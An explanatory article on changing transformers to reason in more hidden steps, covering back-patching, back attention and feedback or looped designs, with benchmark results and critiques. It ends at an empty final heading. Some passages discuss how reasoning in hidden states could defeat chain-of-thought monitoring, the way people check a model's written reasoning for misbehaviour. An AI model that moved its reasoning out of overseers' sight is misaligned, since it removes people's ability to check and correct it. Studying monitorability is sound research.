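# Changing the transformer so that it can reason in more steps before it writes: back attention, looped layers and added depth

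## Why the first answer can come too late for the second

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which word is likely to come next. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a neural network design that passes its input through a fixed number of processing stages, called layers. The number of layers limits how many steps of work, each depending on the one before, the model can do before it has to write something. Researchers have proposed several changes that would raise this limit. Much of the recent argument for them starts from the odd fact that a model that answers two simple questions correctly often goes wrong when they are combined into one.

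A model needs two facts to complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono". It needs to know that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the first fact supplies the subject of the second. The question never names Lennon, who is the bridge entity, so the model has to identify him.

The model can do this in writing, first stating that the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon and then giving the answer. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought. The model can also answer at once, in which case any representation of Lennon has to be in the numbers it computes before writing its first word. This is called latent reasoning, and models are much worse at it.

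How much worse depends on the model. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a forum post from around the start of 2026, Greenblatt put questions of this kind to a range of models and made them answer immediately. One example asks for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were raised somewhat by filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% on two-hop questions. Gemini's scores are also slightly uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off and had to suppress it with a workaround.

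### What a layer does

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token then keeps a vector of its own all the way up the stack, and every layer updates it. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the update as an addition:

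x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so layer 20 can still use a result that layer 5 wrote. The running total is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes weights over only that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of their hidden states (after a learned transformation) and adds the result to the token's own hidden state. At the word "Imagine", attention can therefore add information from the earlier word "performer", so that one hidden state contains both halves of the first lookup.

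The feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It contains many units, each of which adds its own vector when a particular pattern occurs, so researchers have likened the layer to a memory with keys and values. In a simplified account of the first hop, the hidden state at "Imagine" now contains "performer" and "Imagine", and this combination activates units that add a vector representing John Lennon. In real models, attention also does part of the lookup.

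After the top layer, the model uses only the hidden state of the last token ("is", in the example) to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anything it has worked out at other tokens must have reached that hidden state by then to affect the prediction.

### Up and forward, never down

Attention in layer 10 works on the hidden states that came out of layer 9. Suppose the model arrives at "John Lennon" at the word "Imagine" only at the end of layer 9. Attention can then bring that answer to the word "is" in layer 10 or any layer above it, but layers 1 to 9 have already run without it. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 6 and in no higher layer, it can't use that fact to answer this question.

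Within one pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that in a model with L layers, information travels at most L steps per pass, and that a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. In a standard transformer, information can return to the first layer only through the output. When the model writes "John Lennon", those words re-enter as input at layer 1, and the second lookup can then use every layer.

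Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base a safety argument on the same restriction. If any sufficiently long train of reasoning has to pass through written text, people can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. They warn that new architectures that reason in hidden states could remove this advantage. To measure this risk, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, have since proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

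### The diagnosis

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. For the first hop, they took a question about a singer's mother, changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", and checked whether the hidden state at that point moved towards the name Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases. For the second hop, they strengthened the hidden state's signal for Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the question names him. It did in 60% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did better only on the first hop. The model often seems to form the bridge entity but then make little use of it.

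Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered a reason in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied six open models, four from the LLaMA family and two from the Pythia family, on 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model can answer such a question correctly without taking two hops if it has met the first and last names together in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues treat this shortcut as one of the main difficulties in this kind of test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* So for each model, Biran and colleagues threw out the questions that it still answered correctly when part of the question was missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

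For each model, they drew two groups of 172 to 656 questions from the rest. The model had answered the two-hop questions in the first group correctly, while in the second it had answered each hop correctly when asked separately but failed the combined question.

To find out when Lennon appears, they used Patchscopes, a technique that has a model describe a hidden state in words. They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" after a given layer and pasted it into a different prompt, one that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends on a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present at that layer. They did the same with the hidden state at "is", looking for Yoko Ono.

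On the questions that the models got right, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, and the answer appeared at "is" in 71% to 86%, on average some layers higher. In between, information has to move from the first word to the second. Biran and colleagues cut the attention link between the two words, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. With this test and two other probes, they found a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases across both groups, mostly in the middle layers.

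The lower layers carry out the first lookup, so they must hold facts. The second lookup cannot begin until the first has finished, and by then the computation has reached higher layers, which may not hold the fact about Lennon's wife.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first found at "Imagine", right answers | Same, wrong answers | Answer first found at "is", right answers | Wrong answers with a working back-patch, at "Imagine" / at "is" |
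|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

The middle columns give the mean layer at which Biran and colleagues first found each entity. They are weaker evidence that the bridge entity appears too late than the paper's title suggests. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in the wrong cases than in the right ones, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but by only 0.2 of a layer in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier. The transfer between the words shows a more consistent difference, coming earlier in the wrong cases in five of the six models. In LLaMA 3 8B's wrong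 cases, the transfer appears around layer 7 on average and the bridge entity only around layer 12, so the transfer seems to have happened before the bridge entity was there to pass on.

When LLaMA 3 70B succeeds, the answer is present by layer 31 of 80 on average. This does not fit well with a literal reading of Biran and colleagues' other suggestion, that the model may "run out" of layers. If there is a shortage, it is more likely a shortage of layers that hold the right facts.

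### Back-patching

A more direct test was back-patching, which feeds a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one without changing the model's parameters. Others had already repaired two-hop failures by injecting the bridge entity into the computation, but that requires knowing the entity in advance, and back-patching doesn't. The experimenter runs the question once and saves the hidden state of one word after some later layer, say layer 20. The experimenter then runs the same question again, replaces that word's hidden state at an earlier layer, say layer 8, with the saved one, and lets the pass continue as usual. The layers from there on work on a state that may already contain the result of the first hop.

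Biran and colleagues tried this at "Imagine" and, separately, at "is". Depending on the model and the word, they found a back-patch that produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. The 66%, the figure in the paper's abstract, comes from Pythia 6.9B with the patch at "Imagine". In the LLaMA models, patching worked better at the last word. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, patches at "is" worked best when they copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, which fits the diagnosis.

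For these percentages, the team counted a question as repaired if back-patching worked with any pair of a later layer and an earlier one, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. A success therefore shows that the error can be repaired, but not that it happened because the first answer came too late. No one knows in advance which pair to choose. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, and they expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective for anyone who only wants right answers.

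*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with experiments on an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model was small enough for the researchers to trace the route in detail. The layers up to the fifth looked up the first fact and the layers above it looked up the second, so the model needed another copy, in its upper layers, of every fact it was to use for a second hop. Training encouraged that copy only for facts that had served as a second hop in the training examples. For facts the model had seen only on their own, two-hop accuracy stayed at zero, even after two million training steps. It is harder to establish whether the large models in Biran's study fail for the same reason, because they learned from ordinary text, where nobody controls which facts appear in combination.

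Researchers have responded to the diagnosis in four ways. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) adds an attention step that gives lower layers access to the states that higher layers have produced. Some researchers run the same layers again, a form of the recurrence that Wang and colleagues recommended, so that the facts used for the first hop are available for the second. A simpler remedy is to add depth, and He and colleagues found that small transformers without a chain of thought could handle longer inputs when they had more layers. Other researchers explain the failure differently. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), for example, attributes it to a mismatch between the bridge entity as the model's output and the same entity as its input.

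## Back attention: letting a lower layer read what higher layers found

Back-patching corrects an answer only after an experimenter has tried pairs of layers and found one that works. Back attention builds a similar transfer into the model, which learns during training what to send where. Yu and colleagues developed it from their own diagnosis of two-hop failures, which agrees only partly with the one in *Hopping Too Late*.

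### Stopping at the bridge entity

Yu and colleagues base their diagnosis on questions that put the entity first, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the answer is her husband, Leopold. In "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the word "Imagine" comes after both relations, so the model can use both of them there. In the Mozart question, the model has not yet processed "spouse" when it reaches "mother". Each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so the hidden states at "mother" are the same as in the one-hop question "Mozart's mother is", and in the upper layers they contain a strong signal for "Maria".

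The team took 568 questions in which the subject, the bridge entity and the answer are all people, and looked at how LLaMA 2 7B ranked three names: the right answer, the bridge entity, and the person reached by skipping the first hop (in the example, Mozart's own wife, Constanze). The right answer came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the third name in 5.3%. These shares add up to 100%, so the test seems to have compared only the three names, which is easier than an open question. Still, in almost nine in ten errors, the model stopped at the bridge entity after the first hop.

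To find out why, they developed a method called logit flow. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Logit flow measures how much each small unit in the attention and feed-forward layers does for the word that the model ends up predicting. For a unit in the upper layers, the measure is

importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

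Here s is the predicted word, h is the hidden state that enters the layer and v is the unit's vector. The term p(s | h) is the probability that s would get if h went straight to the output. Units in the lower layers seldom raise the predicted word's probability directly, but they can activate units in higher layers. The method therefore takes the 300 most important attention units and computes how strongly each earlier feed-forward unit activates them. Adding up the scores for each layer and each word shows where the prediction came from.

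Yu and colleagues first mapped this for 889 one-hop questions of 26 types. At the word "Mozart", the lower layers retrieve general features of Mozart, which include both of his parents, without yet singling out either. At "mother" and at the last word, deeper layers combine these features with the relation to identify Maria. In LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31), the general features of a person are in layers 7 to 20, and the combinations of features and relation are in layers 20 to 31.

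A two-hop question needs this sequence twice. After finding Maria, the model has to retrieve her features in layers 7 to 20 and then combine them with "spouse" in layers 20 to 31. When the model answers wrongly, the last word receives "Maria" from the word "mother" only at layer 28. By then layers 7 to 20 have run, and only layers 28 to 31 are left for the second lookup. These layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the state that has just arrived from "mother" raises the score of "Maria" more.

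On the new account, the upper layers contain some of the facts needed for the second hop, and the model uses them, but their effect is too weak to outweigh the bridge entity's. The bridge entity arrives in a form that already favours its own name as the output. Biran and colleagues' "hopping too late" explanation instead suggested that the upper layers may lack the needed fact.

A second test, activation patching, supports the account. The team swapped hidden states between two runs and measured the change in the output. In all three models, the word for the first relation ("mother") had a larger share of the total influence in wrong cases than in right ones. Its share rose from 1.66% in right cases to 5.43% in wrong ones in LLaMA 2 7B, from 4.98% to 18.00% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 11.23% to 21.52% in Llama 3.2 3B. But part of the difference may come from how the team chose the groups. The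 wrong cases are those where the model answered with the bridge entity, and logit flow traces whatever the model predicted. Because the model worked out the bridge entity at "mother", that word would be likely to matter more whenever the bridge entity is the output. The word's influence is also small in absolute terms in LLaMA 2 7B, the model for which the team worked out the layer-28 account.

The same errors are also consistent with a mismatch between how the model represents the bridge entity as an output and as an input. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces this mismatch to fine-tuning, which stores a new fact as an answer to give. A model with this mismatch would also tend to stop at the bridge entity, no matter how many layers it had left.

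### The second pass

If information about Maria reaches the last word too late, at layer 28, one remedy is to run the model a second time and supply that information at layer 6.

In the first pass, the model processes the question as usual and keeps the hidden states of every word at every layer. The added attention step then connects a chosen lower layer to the layers above it. Each word's state at the lower layer yields a query, a vector that stands for what the word needs. Each saved state from the higher layers yields a key, which the query is compared with, and a value, which is the content to pass on. The result is

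B = softmax( (h_s W_q)(h_t W_k)ᵀ / √d ) (h_t W_v) W_o

where h_s holds the states that enter the lower layer, h_t holds the states from higher layers and d is the width of the queries and keys. The softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. The model adds B to the input of the lower layer and runs again from there to the top. Its answer comes from this second pass.

Ordinary attention uses the same formula but takes queries, keys and values from a single layer. The four W matrices are new, and Yu and colleagues train only these when they add back attention to a finished model. In the large models they let h_t include all the higher layers at once, so attention at each word can draw on a particular earlier word at a particular layer.

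In the ideal case, the last word of the Mozart question gives nearly all its weight to the upper-layer states at "mother". Layer 6 then receives Maria, layers 7 to 20 can retrieve her features, and the layers above can find her husband. A trained model came close to this, with its strongest weights running from the last word to "mother" at layers 27 to 30. But this is only one example, and a model could reach Leopold in one hop because he was also Mozart's father. The weights also show only where the model read from, not whether the later layers used Maria to look up her husband.

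Unlike back-patching, the method adds to the lower state without overwriting it, and it can carry a result from one word to another.

Yu and colleagues estimate that back attention takes about 1.8 times the computation per token. This agrees with a simple count, since 26 layers run twice when back attention is at layer 6 of a 32-layer model. The repeated layers also add to the opaque serial depth. Yu and colleagues argue that the method still takes much less computation than a chain of thought, which may need many tokens to reach an answer that back attention gives in a few. But they do not report how accurate the same models are with a chain of thought, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using back attention instead.

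### Addition with one layer

The first experiment used small transformers trained from scratch on addition. The data contained 12,150 sums of two numbers and 6,188 sums of three numbers, all between 0 and 99. A sum of three numbers resembles a two-hop question, because the model can add two of the numbers first and then needs that result to add the third.

A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy and a two-layer transformer 92.5%. One layer with back attention reached 93.8% with 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters. The paper reports a single accuracy for each model and no variation across repeated runs, so the 1.3-point lead over the two-layer model means little. The ten-point gain over the plain one-layer model is less likely to be due to chance.

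Where that gain comes from is less clear. A one-layer model has no higher layer to read from, so back attention reads the layer's own output from the first pass. Write f for the layer and x for its input. The first pass computes f(x), and back attention then computes

f(x + B), with B drawn from f(x)

A layer adds to its input, so f(x) = x + g(x) for some change g(x). Running the same layer twice in a row therefore gives

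f(f(x)) = f(x + g(x))

The two expressions differ only in the input to the second run. If B equaled g(x), back attention would be the same as running a layer twice. B can't equal g(x) in general, because it passes through a bottleneck of 160 numbers while the hidden states have 440. But back attention also has an extra attention step with its own parameters, which can bring in results from earlier words before the layer runs again.

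Yu and colleagues do not report results for a small looped transformer, which would run one layer twice without back attention and need even fewer parameters. Their experiment shows that a second run of the same layer, with a learned connection in between, can replace a second layer, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the connection. Replacing the second layer this way also doesn't save computation, since both designs make two layer passes and back attention adds a step between them.

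### Five pretrained models

The team next added back attention to the original Llama 7B, trained the model on sums of three numbers and tried each layer as the lower layer. Without back attention, the model got 67.1% right. Accuracy varied widely when back attention was in layers 0 to 5, peaked at 93.2% at layer 6 and declined steadily above that. Their diagnosis predicts this decline, because fewer layers remain to use a result that arrives higher up.

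They then used layer 6 in five newer models without searching for the best layer in each. The preprint covered four of these models, and the version published at the EMNLP 2025 conference added Qwen2.5 14B. Of the five datasets, SVAMP and MultiArith contain arithmetic word problems, 1DC has short calculations with one-digit numbers, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps. The fifth, TwoHop, comes from Biran and colleagues.

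| Model | 1DC | SVAMP | MultiArith | TwoHop | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 97.0 | 55.7 → 69.3 | 21.1 → 88.9 | 11.5 → 47.8 | 65.1 → 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 → 98.5 | 56.0 → 70.7 | 30.0 → 86.2 | 8.8 → 42.7 | 65.4 → 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3 → 92.9 | 44.3 → 62.0 | 15.0 → 52.8 | 6.5 → 37.0 | 62.0 → 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 → 87.4 | 63.0 → 71.7 | 26.1 → 47.2 | 8.8 → 40.1 | 71.5 → 87.8 |
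| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.0 → 98.2 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 87.9 | 3.9 → 34.6 | 71.2 → 91.4 |

Each cell gives the accuracy in percent before and after. Accuracy improved in all 25 combinations, and on TwoHop every model gained between 30 and 37 points. The paper's text describes gains from 15% to over 70%, but the table contains gains of 1.3 and 5.1 points (both for Qwen2.5) and none above 67.8.

### Training as a rival explanation

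The table compares untuned models ("before") with models that have back attention and were also trained on the task ("after"). The published version includes no model that received the same training without the second pass, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to back attention and how much to training. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that back attention substantially improved accuracy but does not mention the baseline.

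Training alone could raise accuracy by teaching a model to give a bare number instead of starting to write out a solution. That would fit the MultiArith results, where Llama 3 8B started at 21.1% and gained 67.8 points, while Qwen2.5 started at 82.8% and gained 5.1. On two-hop questions, training could also teach a model to avoid answering with the bridge entity. By the team's count, the bridge entity scored higher than the right answer in 42.4% of the person-to-person cases. Lowering its score would correct some of these answers even if the second lookup did not improve.

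A fair comparison must also account for the number of trained parameters. The preprint said that back attention adds 0.002% to the model's parameters, but the published version omits this figure. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.002% is about 160,000. The hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers each, so four matrices within that budget could have an inner width of only about 10. With the width of 160 used in the addition experiment, they would contain about 2.6 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model. Both shares are tiny, but training so few extra parameters can greatly change a model's accuracy even when they pass no information from higher layers to lower ones.

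Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, give the clearest evidence of this. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to tune a model by training a small add-on while the original parameters stay fixed. Theirs acts on the hidden state at the entrance of one layer:

h → s·h + B·A·h

Matrix A compresses the state to eight numbers, matrix B (unrelated to the B above) expands them again, and s is a single number that stayed very close to 1. In Qwen3 8B, the add-on has 65,537 parameters. It treats each word separately and cannot read higher layers. The model still runs only once.

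The team gave Qwen3 8B a set of invented facts in the prompt and asked questions that combined two to five of them. Tuning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 97.4%. On six-hop questions, which were not in the training data, it rose from 23% to 88%. Gains were smaller on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about real text: 11.4 points for Qwen3 8B, 9.4 for OLMo 3 7B and 17.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Untuned models can evidently have much more usable depth than their answers show. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) had earlier reported a similar improvement. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one distracting chain of facts, LLaMA 2 7B could also pick out the relevant chain among five.

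The plain LoRA also works much better low in the model, so back attention's dependence on the choice of layer is weaker evidence that its gains come from more than training on the task. On MuSiQue, the LoRA scored 13 points higher at layer 6 of Qwen3 8B than at layer 30. Jin and colleagues explain this by a short range of middle layers that carry a result from one fact to the next, so a change has to come early enough for those layers to act on it. Back attention's peak at layer 6 in Llama 7B could have the same cause.

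Running layers a second time can still improve accuracy beyond what training alone achieves. Jin and colleagues tested models on programs in which each line refers back to an earlier one, with 64 lines to follow. The untuned Qwen3 8B got 10% right, and a tuned model got 34% in one pass. Running layers 14 to 22 a second time, also with training, raised this to 66%, and a third run raised it to 92%. This kind of comparison is missing for back attention, although the test used chains far longer than two steps.

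In all of these experiments the facts were in the prompt. In TwoHop the model has to retrieve them from its own parameters, and LoRA has done much worse at teaching that. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The model answered nearly all one-hop questions correctly. The team then used LoRA to tune it on two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Accuracy reached only 8% for the group of people that the training questions came from and stayed at 1% for everyone else. Larger LoRAs did not help. Full fine-tuning taught the model to answer two-hop questions about the first group, but damaged what it knew about the others.

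If this carries over to larger models, ordinary tuning might not raise Llama 3 8B from 11.5% to 47.8% on TwoHop, and back attention would account for some of the gain. But GPT-2 Small is a poor stand-in for Llama 3, because its pretraining text in this test contained no combined facts, while Llama 3 was trained on ordinary text that contains many. The arithmetic results are easier to attribute to training than the TwoHop result. Settling the question would require tuning the same five models on the same data with a LoRA of similar size. No one seems to have published that comparison or an independent replication.

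### Facts that training never combined

Even a tuned baseline would leave open how hard the test was, because a two-hop test can be easy or nearly impossible depending on which facts the training questions have already combined. Yu and colleagues give the size of each of the five datasets (3,484 questions for TwoHop) but do not say how they divided them into training and test questions. A random division could easily put the same second hop in both sets. When they selected questions for their diagnosis, they limited repeated answers because pairs such as the United States and Washington came up so often. They do not say whether they did the same for training.

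The small transformer that Wang and colleagues trained never learned to use a fact for the second hop if that fact had appeared in training only on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same in another eight-layer model. That model did eventually learn to answer if the second fact had been part of a combination in training, even if the first had not.

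Their explanation is that the lower layers have already found the answer to a one-hop question, and the upper layers merely convert it into output. A linear formula could predict the top layer's state from the state after layer 5 almost perfectly on one-hop questions, but much less well on two-hop questions. The team then trained the upper layers on the single facts again, presenting the facts as hidden states. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions that had failed, although this training contained no two-hop examples and the model still ran only once.

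These harder questions would be a good test of back attention. If it makes Maria's identity available to layers that hold facts about her, the model should answer correctly even when the fact about her marriage was never part of a training combination. Accuracy should fall sharply if back attention only helps the model learn combinations like those in the training questions.

No one has run this test on back attention, but Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a stricter one on a related design in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They tested small models on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of them correctly, so a second pass was not enough by itself. Their own models, called Baton, also run the same layers twice, but they pass the bridge entity to the second run as a token embedding,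 the form in which a word first enters the model. When trained to predict only the answer, two of the three Baton variants answered almost every question correctly.

What a model sends back may therefore matter as much as whether it sends anything. The lower layers normally receive representations of words, while back attention gives them a mixture of upper-layer states. Its matrices could learn to convert these states into word-like representations, but only from the entities in the training questions, so the conversion may not work for new entities.

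Baton's success also depended on how it was trained. Language models normally learn to predict every token of a text, not only the answers to questions. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton that way, its accuracy on the new bridge entities rose at first and then fell. The model could still recall both facts separately, but it got worse at the second hop.

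## Feeding upper-layer states into the processing of later tokens

Back attention gives lower layers the results of higher ones by running the model twice over the same text. During generation, a model could do this with only one run per token. It writes one token at a time, so the previous token has already been through every layer when the model starts on a new one. The model can then feed the previous token's upper-layer states into the lower layers as they process the new token.

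In "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", layer 6 at the word "is" could then use the state of "Imagine" from after layer 9 or layer 20, which may represent Lennon. The model would still have layers 6 and up to identify his wife.

### One memory for all layers

The idea goes back to the Feedback Transformer, which Fan, Lavril and colleagues presented in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). When this model has finished a token, it merges the token's states from all layers into one memory vector:

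m(t) = s(0)·x(t, 0) + s(1)·x(t, 1) + … + s(L)·x(t, L)

x(t, l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, and x(t, 0) is the token's input vector. The model learns the shares s, which add up to 1. Every layer of every later token attends to these memory vectors instead of to the earlier tokens' states at its own level.

The largest gains came on tasks in which a value keeps changing. In one, a model must track variables through 100 short program statements, such as "add 1 to y if x equals 4". Each time a standard transformer updates a variable, the new value is at least one layer above the old one, so a four-layer model soon runs out of layers. It got 33.7% right with three variables, and doubling its layers to eight raised this to only 47.4%. The Feedback Transformer got 99.1%, because its lowest layer can read the latest value from memory and update it again.

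Gains on ordinary text were smaller. In English–German translation, a model with a single decoder layer had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 28.3 with feedback and 27.3 without it. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, a Feedback Transformer with 126 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.3 (lower means better prediction), while a standard transformer with 140 million reached 19.9.

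### Why training slows down

During training, the whole text is known in advance, so a standard transformer can process all tokens together, one layer at a time. The Feedback Transformer has to process tokens one at a time, because layer 1 of each token needs the previous token's memory vector, which doesn't exist until the previous token has passed through the top layer.

In training, a standard 32-layer model processes a text of 1,000 tokens in 32 sequential steps. A feedback model with the same number of layers needs 32 steps for each token, or 32,000 in total. When generating text of that length, both models need 32,000 steps, because neither can start on a token before it has generated the previous one.

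Training takes a similar amount of computation with or without feedback, but with feedback the hardware must process the tokens of a text one after another instead of all at once. The slowdown was far less than a thousandfold because a chip can process many texts in parallel. Training on the Wikipedia articles took Fan and colleagues 3.5 days with feedback and 1.2 days without. Writing was faster with feedback, at 2,176 words per second compared with 592, mainly because all the layers share one set of stored keys and values.

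*Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) reduces the waiting by sending states further ahead. If each token receives feedback from the token ten places earlier, the model can process ten tokens in parallel, and the 32,000 steps in the example become 3,200. But the longest chain of computation also becomes ten times shorter, so the model loses part of the depth that the feedback was meant to add.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

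Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep nearly all of the parallelism by approximating the feedback during training. Their model passes on only the top-layer state, which a standard transformer discards once it has chosen the next token. The token itself carries little information: a choice from their vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens amounts to less than 17 bits, while the state has 1,536 numbers. The full-bandwidth transformer combines the two to form its next input:

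input(t) = W_H h(t−1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(t))

Here h(t−1) is the top-layer state of the previous token, and e(t) is the vector of the token that the model has just written. σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element, so the new token controls how much of each part of the old state is passed on. This adds two matrix multiplications per token, which slowed writing by 2.3% in one test.

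Training starts with an ordinary pass over the text. In each extra pass, every token's input combines its own vector with the preceding token's top-layer state from the previous pass. These states already exist, so the model can again process the tokens in parallel. With 32 layers, two passes take 64 sequential steps and three take 96, whatever the length of the text. However, each extra pass carries the feedback only one token further, while the feedback continues for hundreds of tokens when the model is used.

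Wang and colleagues limited the extra compute by using additional passes only late in training. They trained on 75% of the text with one pass, 22% with two and 3% with three, an average of 1.28 passes. Without the three-pass share, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than in training, but a model trained with it on 200 billion tokens remained stable over 1,000 passes. The same schedule failed at 400 billion tokens. One remedy was to use three passes for the whole last quarter of training, which took 1.5 times the normal compute.

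The models have about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows their scores in percent after tuning to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Test | Standard, 200 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 200 billion, feedback off | Same model, feedback on | Standard, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
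| GSM8K | 62.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 40.3 |

The two middle columns show the same trained model with and without the extra connection, a comparison that is missing for back attention. Switching the feedback on added between 1.4 and 3.4 points. On HumanEval, more than half of the gain over the standard model was present with the feedback off, so that part must come from the different training.

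On all four tests, the feedback model also came within a point of the standard model trained on twice as much text, or slightly beat it. Its pretraining took as much computation as one pass over 256 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion for that standard model. Even including the later tuning, which used three passes throughout, the feedback model needed about a quarter less training computation.

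Without worked examples to imitate, the untuned model also tended to write shorter solutions when feedback was on. This effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues take the shorter solutions as a sign that the model was doing some of its reasoning in hidden states instead of in the text, and they acknowledge that their design makes a chain of thought harder to monitor.

### Which layer to send back

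The top layer may be a poor source for the first answer to a two-hop question. At "Imagine", it is used to predict the next word, "is". Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity in roughly the lowest third of the layers, and the top layer's state may no longer represent it clearly.

In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested different sources for the fed-back state in two models, with the same parameters, computation and training data. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks of layers in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. The advantage over the top block was small, and each result comes from a single run. In their own design, every attention and feed-forward step can draw on the previous token's outputs at its own level and above, with weights that depend on the content. This design predicted text better than the full-bandwidth design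 at all three sizes tested, up to 4 billion parameters.

Most of the benefit came from intermediate layers and from layers only slightly above the one receiving the feedback. Feedback from these layers is good for predicting ordinary text, but a second reasoning hop may need facts from layers much further down.

The compute savings were also modest. At 1.6 billion parameters, the model did as well as a standard one trained on 1.38 times as much text. But the last quarter of its training took two passes, which raised its training compute to about 1.25 times the normal amount, so the net saving was roughly a tenth.

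Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T^2MLR*, also found that feedback worked better in the middle of the model. In a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters, they sent a state from layer 18 back to layer 13 of the next token. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 44.1%, compared with 43.4% when the feedback ran from the top layer to the bottom one and 42.8% for a standard transformer of the same size. But training took two to four times as long, because their method uses many more passes through the looped-back layers. A standard transformer given that much training time could score higher than theirs.

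### No direct test on two-hop questions

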